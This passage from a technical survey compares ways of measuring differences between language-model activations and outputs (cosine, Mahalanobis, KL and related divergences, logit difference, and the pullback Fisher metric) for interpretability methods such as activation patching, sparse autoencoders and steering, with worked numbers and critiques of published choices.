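$$d_{\cos}(x, \hat{x}) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\lVert x \rVert_2 \, \lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. Scaling either vector by a positive number does not change it, so growth in the norm of the residual stream does not affect it. Like Euclidean distance, it stays the same when both vectors are rotated together.

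Athreya and Rosen make cosine distance the default in HOLE because, they argue, activations carry meaning mainly through their direction. They consider Euclidean distance appropriate where something such as batch normalisation keeps lengths within bounds. Their further claim that cosine distance escapes the concentration of distances in high dimensions is doubtful. For activations of equal length r, the squared Euclidean distance is 2r² times the cosine distance, so the two measures rank all pairs identically. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random Gaussian vectors has a standard deviation of only 1/64 around zero, so their cosine distances cluster near 1.

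Discarding length also hides some errors. The L1 penalty in SAE training makes feature activations too small, so a reconstruction may point in exactly the right direction but be 20% too short. Its cosine distance from the original is then zero, while its relative error is 20%. RMSNorm would undo the shrinkage in the next layer's input, but that layer would still add an update of the usual size to a shorter vector, so the original content would make up a smaller share of the final sum.

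Cosine similarity also depends on the choice of origin. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If their mean is (10, 0), centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1, although the Euclidean distance between them is unchanged. Lawson and colleagues subtracted each layer's mean before computing cosines between adjacent layers, to control for changes in length. Cosine already ignores length, but centring is useful because it removes the offset that all activations at a layer share.

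Cosine distance is also not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a distance of 0.29, but the direct distance from 0 to 90 degrees is 1. A researcher who needs the triangle inequality can use the angle between the vectors, which satisfies it.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance standardises along the directions in which the data actually vary, whatever the axes. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. For an error $e = \hat{x} - x$,

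$$D(x, \hat{x}) = \sqrt{e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{(u_i \cdot e)^2}{\lambda_i}}$$

The vectors $u_i$ are the principal directions of the data, which are uncorrelated and at right angles to each other, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$. The formula on the right therefore measures the error along each $u_i$ in standard deviations of the data in that direction.

Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.99. An error of length 1 that moves both coordinates the same way has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.71, because the data vary a lot in that direction. An error of length 1 that moves them in opposite ways has a Mahalanobis distance of 10, because the data vary little in that direction. Standardising each coordinate gives both errors a length of 1.

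In exchange for the extra computation we get a much stronger invariance. Suppose an invertible matrix A transforms all the activations. The error becomes $Ae$ and the covariance becomes $A \Sigma A^\top$, so

$$(Ae)^\top (A \Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (Ae) = e^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1} \Sigma^{-1} A^{-1} A e = e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$$

Rotation, rescaling of single coordinates and any mixture of the two leave the distance unchanged, provided the researcher recomputes the covariance.

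The main difficulty also comes from dividing by $\lambda_i$, which magnifies errors in low-variance directions. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to D² in a direction with variance 1, but 100 in a direction with variance 0.0001. Directions with tiny variances may contain mostly numerical noise and are the hardest to estimate. In 4,096 dimensions, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 4,096 or fewer activations, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least one direction, so the matrix has no inverse.

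The usual remedy is to add a small constant ρ to every variance and invert Σ + ρI. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* lists 15 such constants, from 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1. In a direction with no sampled variance, an error of 0.1 adds 10¹³ to D² with the smallest constant and 0.1 with the largest. Adding ρ also means that general linear maps can change the distance, although rotations still have no effect. A Mahalanobis distance between activations is therefore hard to reproduce without knowing ρ and the number of activations used to estimate Σ.

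### How large is a normal Mahalanobis distance?

Mahalanobis distance can also measure how far a single activation lies from the mean of natural activations. The average squared distance is easy to derive:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)\right] = \operatorname{trace}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d$$

Each of the d directions contributes 1 to D² on average, so the average of D² is d for any distribution with an invertible covariance. A natural activation therefore typically lies about √d from the mean, which is 64 for d = 4,096. If the activations are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and the standard deviation of D is only about 0.7. Almost all natural activations would then have distances between 61 and 67.

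The familiar distance threshold of 2 flags about 5% of Gaussian data in one dimension, but 95% in ten. The chance that a natural Gaussian activation falls below this threshold in 4,096 dimensions is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) nevertheless gives 2 as the default threshold. The paper describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of the library's tools fits a mean and covariance to natural activations and flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds the threshold. The printed formula does not divide by the dimension, and one of the two models in the paper's experiments has activations with 4,096 coordinates. If the code follows the formula and regularises only lightly, it will flag essentially every natural activation. The main exceptions would be replacements very close to the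 mean, including mean ablation, which would always pass because its distance is exactly zero.

The error also affects the next step, in which Nadaf's tool labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if it changes the difference in score between two answers by at least 10% of the original difference, and "harmless" otherwise. If the tool flags every patch, the label depends only on the size of the effect, not on whether the activation was unusual. Dividing D by √d would not fix the threshold. A typical activation would then score 1, and the tool would flag only activations with a raw distance above 128, where the squared distance is more than four times its normal value. A large enough ρ could bring typical distances below 2, but only by suppressing nearly all the directions. The paper's reported experiments do not use the tool, so the problem affects people who adopt the default but not Nadaf's findings.

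Other software adjusts for dimension. By default, an outlier detector in Docs.rs' *u-insight 0.9.1* flags points whose D² falls in the top 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate. For 4,096 coordinates, the threshold on D is about 65.4.

Even that threshold assumes a Gaussian distribution and a well-estimated covariance. If Σ is estimated from 8,192 Gaussian activations, new activations from the same distribution have an average D² of about 2d, so their typical distance is about 90 instead of 64. With 40,960 activations the typical distance is still 67, and a threshold of 65.4 would flag nearly all new activations. It is safer to set the threshold from the distribution of D over natural activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ. A large distance does not by itself show that an intervention is misleading.

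### High variance and importance

All these corrections use statistics of the activations, such as their lengths, means and covariances, which don't depend on how later layers use the activations. Suppose two networks are identical up to layer 10, but after that one ignores the first coordinate and the other uses only that coordinate. Their layer 10 activations are identical on the same inputs, so every distance in this section gives both networks the same score for any given replacement. Yet losing the first coordinate has no effect on the first network's output, while the second network loses all the information it uses from layer 10.

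Timkey and van Schijndel found a milder version of this in real networks. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed these probabilities. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in the final layer of BERT.

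LLaMA2-7B depends on the mean of its massive activations but barely uses the variation around it, even though that variation is large in Euclidean terms. Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. When they instead set the massive activations to their averages over 100 passages, accuracy was 68.94%. The two largest entries have standard deviations of 141 and 83, so this replacement typically moves the first token's activation by a Euclidean distance of about 160, seven times the length of an ordinary activation. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network uses these entries as constants.

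The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether outliers matter. Timkey and van Schijndel intervened near the end of the network, whereas Sun and colleagues intervened at layer 2, before almost all of the computation. This difference in depth probably explains part of the conflict, although the models and the types of outlier also differ.

FVU also does poorly as a predictor of damage to the output. Lawson and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Here are five of their eight models:

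| Model | FVU | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

Llama had the worst FVU of the eight models but the smallest rise in loss. GPT-2 small had the second-best FVU but the second-largest rise. Differences between the models could account for some of this, but a similar mismatch appeared within a single model. Applying a learned linear map to the activations of Pythia-410m before training the SAE lowered the FVU from 0.081 to 0.073, yet the rise in loss doubled to 0.827. The two FVUs are not strictly comparable, because Lawson and colleagues computed the lower one on the transformed activations. Rescaling by effect on the output, instead of by the spread of the data, requires information from later layers.

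## KL divergence, and why it needs probability distributions

The simplest way to bring the later layers into a comparison is to run them, with and without the replacement, and compare the two next-token distributions. If the original run gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the patched run gives it $q_i$, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the biased and fair coins compared earlier, p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), so KL(p‖q) is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. In the other direction, KL(q‖p) is 0.5 ln 0.556 + 0.5 ln 5, or −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats. Individual terms can be negative, but the total can't be if both lists sum to one. Otherwise, the formula no longer measures difference. For example, it gives −1.39 for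 (1, 1) and (2, 2).

### What each direction penalises

KL(original‖replacement) averages over the tokens that are likely in the original run, so it grows when the replacement loses one of them. KL(replacement‖original) averages over the tokens that are likely after the replacement, so it grows when the replacement introduces a token that the original run all but excluded. Suppose the original distribution over three tokens is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01):

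| Replacement | KL(original‖replacement) | KL(replacement‖original) |
|---|---|---|
| Loses a likely token: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Promotes an unlikely token: (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The two directions rank these replacements in opposite orders.

Researchers usually put the original network's output distribution first. For example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) measures KL from the output of the clean, unpatched run. If the original network generated a text and the patched network had to predict it, KL(original‖replacement) would be the patched network's average extra loss per token. The loss on real text is a narrower measurement because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next.

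Putting the original first penalises new behaviour only slightly, though. If a replacement moves a share ε of the probability to tokens to which the original gives zero probability, and scales down everything else equally, KL(original‖replacement) is −ln(1 − ε). For ε = 0.01 that is about 0.01 nats, while the reverse direction is infinite. A researcher who claims that an edit introduces nothing new should therefore report the reverse direction too. When every probability changes by only a small fraction, the choice of direction hardly matters, because the two agree to second order.

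### Relatives with an upper limit

KL has no upper limit, and a single token can make it infinite. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) encountered this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* when searching for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that carry out a task. In Pythia-160M, the softmax rounded very small probabilities to zero, which made the KL divergence infinite. KL otherwise gave them no qualitatively different results. In the 16-bit format float16, a logit 18 below the largest one is enough to produce a zero. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids the problem.

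Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot become infinite, because it compares each distribution with their average, $m = (p + q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2 (0.693 nats), and its square root is a metric. For the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.102 nats. Total variation is half the L1 distance between the two distributions, which is 0.4 here. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event, so it is the easiest of these measures to explain. Hellinger distance is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2, which is 0.325 here. Total variation and Hellinger distance are both metrics with a maximum of 1.

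Pinsker's inequality connects KL to total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

In the example, the bound is 0.43, close to the true total variation of 0.4. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees that no event's probability has changed by more than 0.1. However, a small total variation doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. If a token's probability falls from 0.001 to zero and the other tokens share the difference, total variation is 0.001 but KL(original‖replacement) is infinite.

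Hellinger distance is convenient because we can use ordinary Euclidean tools once we take the square roots of the probabilities. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They reduced each output to the probabilities of the seven days plus the remaining probability, took square roots, and fitted a smooth curve through the average output for each answer. Distances along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along a similar curve through the layer 28 activations. For straight-line distances between the activations, the correlation was 0.89. For months of the year, the correlations were 0.89 using distances along the activation curve and 0.53 using straight-line distances.

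### Getting from activations to distributions

Running the rest of the network requires no assumptions about what an activation means, but it leaves a choice of which token positions to measure. Replacing an activation at one token can change the predictions at that token and every later one, but not at earlier ones. If the KL divergence is 2 nats at the patched token and zero at the other 99, the average over all 100 is 0.02 nats. Anyone reporting a KL divergence therefore needs to say which positions it covers.

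Some evidence suggests that the extra computation is worthwhile. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, a 2026 paper, builds models of intermediate size by putting layers from a large teacher model into a smaller student. Choosing the layers by their effect on output KL gave much better models than choosing them by cosine similarity. Choosing by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, worked almost as well as KL, especially on classification tasks. This is probably because a strong teacher's predictions resemble the real next tokens, so matching either ranks the layers similarly.

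A lens is cheaper. The tuned lens differs from the logit lens in first applying a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, learned separately for each layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training minimizes the KL divergence between the decoded distribution and the network's final output. But the match is imperfect, and the lens's error affects any comparison. Two activations may differ in a way that a later attention head uses but the lens doesn't decode. The lens can also show a difference that later layers would have erased.

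*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gives an example of the first kind of failure. The paper studies steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change whether a model refuses a request. For one such vector in Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens returned tokens unrelated to refusal, such as "httphttps" and "disambiguazione". When the researchers multiplied the vector by the matrices through which individual attention heads read and write before applying the logit lens, the top tokens included "forbidding" and "prohibition", so the vector did contain information about refusal, but in a form that the unembedding matrix could not decode.

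Replacing KL with a metric such as total variation helps limit the effect of the decoder's error, because a metric satisfies the triangle inequality and KL does not. The total variation between two final outputs is at most the total variation between the two decoded distributions plus the decoder's errors on the two activations.

If the objects are clouds of activations, a researcher can instead fit a probability density to each cloud and compute the KL divergence between the densities. For Gaussians with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and covariances $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ in $d$ dimensions, the formula is

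$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_0) - d + (\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_1^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0) + \ln\frac{\det \Sigma_1}{\det \Sigma_0}\right]$$

If the covariances are equal, this reduces to half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means. If they differ, small discrepancies add up over the dimensions. Suppose the means are equal but the first cloud has 10% more variance in every direction. Each direction then contributes 0.0023 nats, for a total of 9.6 nats over 4,096 dimensions.

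Estimation error adds up in the same way. If we fit one Gaussian to each of two independent samples from the same distribution, the expected KL divergence between the fits is roughly the number of parameters, about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions, divided by the sample size. With a million activations in each sample, that is about 8.4 nats, although the true divergence is zero. We can estimate this error by splitting the natural activations in half and measuring the divergence between the halves. This baseline does not test whether a Gaussian was a reasonable choice, and the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are a reason to doubt that it was. Wasserstein distance needs no fitted density and stays finite when the two clouds of activations don't overlap.

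### What goes wrong with a softmax over raw activations

Applying a softmax to the activation itself gives positive numbers that sum to one, so the KL divergence can be computed. But the softmax treats the coordinates as competing alternatives, as it should for logits over a vocabulary, and the coordinates of a residual stream are not competing alternatives.

The activations (10, 0, 0) and (10, 3, 0) are a Euclidean distance of 3 apart. The softmax gives the first coordinate more than 99.9% of the probability in both cases, so the KL divergence is only 0.0007 nats. If the first coordinate is 0 instead of 10 in both activations, the Euclidean distance is still 3, but the KL divergence is 0.996 nats. The size of the first coordinate changes the measured error in the second by a factor of more than 1,000.

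Rotating the activations also changes the KL divergence between their softmaxes. A half turn about the third axis takes the two activations to (−10, 0, 0) and (−10, −3, 0). The Euclidean distance between them is still 3, but the KL divergence rises from 0.0007 to 0.86 nats. Because a network can compute the same function with a rotated residual stream, applying a softmax to raw activations gives two different KL divergences for functionally the same error.

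Softmax removes other differences completely. Adding 100 to every coordinate doesn't change its output, so (10, 0, 0) and (110, 100, 100) have a divergence of zero. Massive activations would hide almost all differences in the rest of the vector, because softmax would give the largest one practically all the probability.

A related problem is to put activations into the KL formula with no normalisation at all. Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, trained classifiers whose hidden representations should be similar for different demographic groups. They compared four distances as the training penalty, and defined the KL version as

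$$\frac{1}{N_s}\left\lVert H_0 \cdot \log\frac{H_0}{H_1} \right\rVert_1$$

where $H_0$ and $H_1$ hold the hidden representations of $N_s$ people sampled from each group. The paper describes no step that turns these representations into probability distributions. The code may contain one, but the formula as printed is not a KL divergence. The logarithm is undefined whenever corresponding entries have opposite signs. Even for valid distributions, the norm would change the answer if it applies entry by entry, because it adds the absolute values of the terms. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) it would give 0.690 instead of 0.368.

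In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on a data set about reoffending, the KL penalty had the lowest overall score, 78.4, against 80.4 for mean squared error, 82.2 for a version of Wasserstein distance and 82.7 for cosine similarity. They attribute Wasserstein's fairness advantage over KL to its use of the geometry of the space. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it if the KL penalty never compared distributions. The standard deviations over five runs, up to 4.8 points, are also larger than most of the gaps between scores.

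Software does little to prevent such mistakes. The first argument to PyTorch's kl_div function must be log-probabilities, but the function does not check that either argument is normalised. It also takes the arguments in the opposite order from the usual notation, so the original distribution goes second.

### KL and narrower output metrics

Even when the outputs are valid probability distributions, a researcher who patches activations has to choose between KL and simpler metrics, such as the probability of the correct answer, its logarithm, accuracy, or logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda favour logit difference on a narrow task because it suits the way a transformer adds up its components' outputs. Apart from the final normalisation, a component's output to the residual stream changes the logit difference by a fixed amount, whereas its effect on a probability depends on what the other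 components have added.

Suppose a component raises the logit of the correct answer by 2 and leaves all the others alone. The logit difference rises by 2 every time, but the other metrics depend on the starting point:

| Probability before | Probability after | Rise in probability | Rise in log-probability | KL(before‖after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 1.99 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.57 | 0.434 |
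| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

KL behaves much like probability here. The component's effect on it is large when the network is undecided and very small when the answer is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only if the component lifts the correct answer above the most likely wrong one. In a GPT-2 medium example about the location of the Eiffel Tower, Heimersheim and Nanda saw the rank of the correct answer jump around layer 15 and its probability jump around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. A researcher looking for the decisive layer could therefore pick a different one depending on the metric.

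Logit difference is also specific to the tokens it compares. Consider the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", which should end with "Mary". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification. Suppose a replacement reduces the probability of "Mary" from 0.6 to 0.12 and that of "John" from 0.1 to 0.02, and all other tokens gain in proportion. The logit difference between the names stays at ln 6, or 1.79, but the KL divergence is 0.81 nats. Logit difference is suitable for testing a claim about how the network chooses between the two names, but KL is better for testing whether the replacement preserves the whole output, because logit difference would miss this large failure.

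The specificity has a cost, because damage can look like recovery. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on a corrupted prompt that favours the other name. Researchers usually rescale the result of a patch so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

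If a patch breaks the network and makes every logit equal, the logit difference is 0, so the patch scores (0 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 50% recovery. KL divergence reveals the failure, because the divergence from the clean output to a uniform distribution over a 50,000-token vocabulary is 10.8 nats minus the entropy of the clean output. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers, which would also reveal the problem.

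A circuit can score above 100% on logit-difference recovery. Some attention heads consistently lower the logit of the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out may have a larger logit difference than the full network. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) treats the metric as standard practice, but notes this problem and that the score changes with the ablation method. A circuit cannot exceed a perfect score on KL divergence from the full network's output, because the best possible value is zero.

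### When the metric changed the finding

Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices matter for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". In each trial, they ran the second prompt but replaced the feed-forward outputs in five adjacent layers at one token position with those from the first prompt. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

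An earlier theory held that the model retrieves facts at the last subject token. The first figure appears to support that theory strongly, and the second hardly at all. Zhang and Nanda also corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings instead of swapping the landmark. The ratios were then 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so which position had the larger effect depended on the metric.

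They also showed that measuring effects by probability can miss components that harm performance. In the task with John and Mary, GPT-2 small has two known attention heads that make the correct name less likely. After corruption, the correct name's probability was only 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Their test counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so it went undetected, but it was detected when they used logit difference or KL. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability.

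The second result should carry over to larger models, because a probability cannot fall below zero. The token ratios are less certain to do so. Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and again found that the metric influenced the effects across tokens. The more recent tests compare metrics in other settings and have mixed results.

Several papers found close agreement between measures. *Weight Patching* (2026) located the components of Llama-3.1-8B that respond to an instruction, once by output KL and once by similarity to an internal vector. The two maps were nearly identical, although the comparison was visual and covered one task. *What Drives Representation Steering?*, the refusal study, found that logit difference and a directional version of KL performed similarly. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) intervened on models' written reasoning instead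 of their activations, and found that changes in probability and log-probability ranked the results almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. This is reassuring about overall rankings, but the two measures can still disagree on a few components with very small starting probabilities, where change in probability is a poor measure.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) found that replacing tokens and replacing whole words in the input changed the models' output distributions by comparable amounts, but replacing tokens raised the loss on the real text more. Two interventions can therefore have similar divergences but different effects on the loss. The paper covers two model families and one data set.

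Results are hard to compare partly because the same name covers different formulas. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) warns that a "simple logit difference" overlooks components that work by lowering the wrong answers' logits. The warning applies when the term means only the change in the correct answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda define it as the difference between the correct and incorrect logits, which includes the effect of those components. The 2025 paper instead compares the change in the correct logit with the change in the average logit over all four options.

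When an answer is longer than one token, the researcher has to choose which tokens to score. *Beyond Patching* (2026) follows earlier work in scoring only the first token of names, such as country names. If the two answers are "South Korea" and "South Africa", and "South" is a token of its own, their first tokens are the same and the logit difference is zero whatever the patch does. The KL divergence at that position can still register a change, but it can't show which country the network would have output. To find out, the researcher has to supply "South" and compare the distributions for the next token.

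## When equal Euclidean distances change the output unequally

Researchers often call a reconstruction faithful because it is close to the original activation in Euclidean distance, but this inference relies on three assumptions. First, the later layers must respond about equally to errors in every direction, or two errors of the same length can have very different effects. Second, the error must be small enough that a description of the network's behaviour near the original activation still holds at the reconstruction. Third, the researcher's claim must be only about the output, since a network can produce nearly the same output by a different computation.

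### A two-token example

Take a network with a vocabulary of two tokens, an activation $(h_1, h_2)$ and logits $(h_1, 0)$. At the activation (2, 5), the first token has a probability of 0.881. Here is what happens when the activation moves by a Euclidean distance of 1:

| Move | New probability of first token | KL(original‖replacement) |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ falls to 1 | 0.731 | 0.067 |
| $h_1$ rises to 3 | 0.953 | 0.041 |
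| $h_2$ changes to 4 or 6 | 0.881 | 0 |

The second coordinate could change by 1,000 without affecting the output, so a large Euclidean error can be harmless. The effect of a unit move also depends on the starting point, and is very small when one token is almost certain.

### The pullback Fisher metric

For small errors, we can calculate the effect of every direction at once. Let $A(z) = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so that the log-probability of token $i$ is $z_i - A(z)$. If an error changes the logits by Δ, substituting into the definition of KL divergence gives exactly

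$$\mathrm{KL} = A(z + \Delta) - A(z) - \sum_i p_i \Delta_i$$

The slope of $A$ with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, so the last term cancels the first-order change in $A$. For small Δ, the second-order term dominates what is left:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i p_i\Delta_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i\Delta_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, and close to zero when only the logit of a token with almost no probability changes.

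We still need to relate the logit changes to the activation. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the final vector, which the unembedding matrix $W$ multiplies, with respect to the activation at the layer of interest. A small error $e$ in that activation changes the final vector by about $Je$ and the logits by about $WJe$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top G\, e, \qquad G = J^\top H J, \qquad H = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

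$H$ is the softmax Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the final vector. $G$ measures the output's sensitivity to changes at an earlier layer and is called the pullback Fisher metric. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive this formula for interventions on the residual stream in *FishBack*. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Jacobian Scopes* why the formula doesn't need second derivatives of the later layers. KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at $e = 0$, so the curvature of those layers affects only the third-order and higher terms.

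In the two-token network, the only non-zero entry of $G$ is the one for $h_1$, which is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.052 for a unit move of $h_1$ in either direction, while the true values are 0.067 in one direction and 0.041 in the other. It correctly gives zero for any change in $h_2$.

That zero means different activations can be at distance zero, so $\sqrt{e^\top G e}$ isn't a metric in the strict sense. The name "metric" comes from geometry, where it means a rule for measuring small steps from a given point. $G$ also changes from one activation to the next.

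The formula looks like squared Mahalanobis distance with $G$ in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and it has the same invariance. If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the activations, the error becomes $Ae$ and the Jacobian becomes $JA^{-1}$, so $Je$ stays the same. But $G$ gives no weight to a direction that has no effect on the later layers' output, even if the activations vary very little in that direction.

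### How unequal the directions are

Euclidean distance determines the KL divergence of a small error only if $G$ is a scaled identity matrix, $cI$, which would make every direction equally sensitive. Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly at four layers of GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, and measured how far it is from the closest such matrix. If $g_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G$, the sensitivities along its principal directions, then

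$$\min_c \frac{\lVert G - cI \rVert_F}{\lVert G \rVert_F} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{k}{d}}, \qquad k = \frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $k$ estimates how many directions share the sensitivity. The median deviation was over 97% at every layer, but this percentage is high for any uneven matrix. For example, a network that responded equally to half of all directions and did not respond to the rest would have a deviation of 71%. The corresponding values of $k$, which range from about 6 to 34 out of 768, are easier to interpret.

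If 34 directions shared all the sensitivity equally, an error confined to them would cause about 23 times as much KL divergence as an average random error of the same length. With 6 directions, the factor would be 128.

Wang and colleagues also report an effective rank, which gives more weight to weakly sensitive directions. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, normalized to sum to 1. The median rises from 18 directions at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11, or from 2.4% to 17% of the dimension. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 coordinates, they obtained only 3 to 6. Those figures are less certain because the calculation kept only 50 directions and left out any sensitivity spread thinly over the rest.

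Interventions on larger models support the same conclusion. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) studied models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. They identified the most sensitive directions at each layer, then added errors of equal length either within those directions or at right angles to them. At almost every layer, the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs was orders of magnitude larger for errors in the sensitive directions. The gap usually widened towards the end of the network.

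### Steering with and without the correction

Unequal sensitivity in theory may make little difference to a particular intervention. Wang and colleagues tested this with steering vectors meant to change the form of the next verb, for example from "run" to "runs", while disturbing the rest of the prediction as little as possible.

Let $q$ be the direction in which the score for the new verb form rises fastest. A step $\delta$ raises the score by about $q \cdot \delta$, so the researcher needs the step with the smallest $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta$ for a given rise ρ. When $G$ is invertible, the solution is

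$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{G^{-1}q}{q^\top G^{-1}q}$$

The Euclidean version replaces $G$ with the identity, so it moves along $q$. Suppose the sensitivities in two dimensions are 1 and 0.01, and $q$ is (1, 1). To raise the score by 1, the Euclidean step is (0.5, 0.5), which has a predicted KL divergence of 0.126. The step that minimizes the predicted KL divergence is about (0.01, 0.99), with a KL divergence of 0.005. This step is longer but changes the output 25 times less. If $q$ were (1, 0), both methods would take the same step, so using $G$ would gain nothing, however unequal the sensitivities.

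For the real models, Wang and colleagues compared the methods at the same probability of the new verb form. They measured KL divergence only over the other tokens, after rescaling those tokens' probabilities to sum to one.

| Model | Layers | Median ratio of Euclidean to pullback KL | Cases where pullback did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 1.30 | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8, 16 | 1.79 | 70% |
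| Qwen3-8B | 6, 18 | 2.45 | 87% |

The correction helps, but these ratios are far smaller than the unevenness of $G$ would allow. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues did not use the pure solution. Progress towards the target was too slow when $G$ was very uneven, so they fixed the share of each step that went along $q$ and used $G$ only to choose the rest. The Qwen3-8B figure also covers only the cases where both methods reached the target, and the Euclidean version reached just 23% to 36% of its targets on that model.

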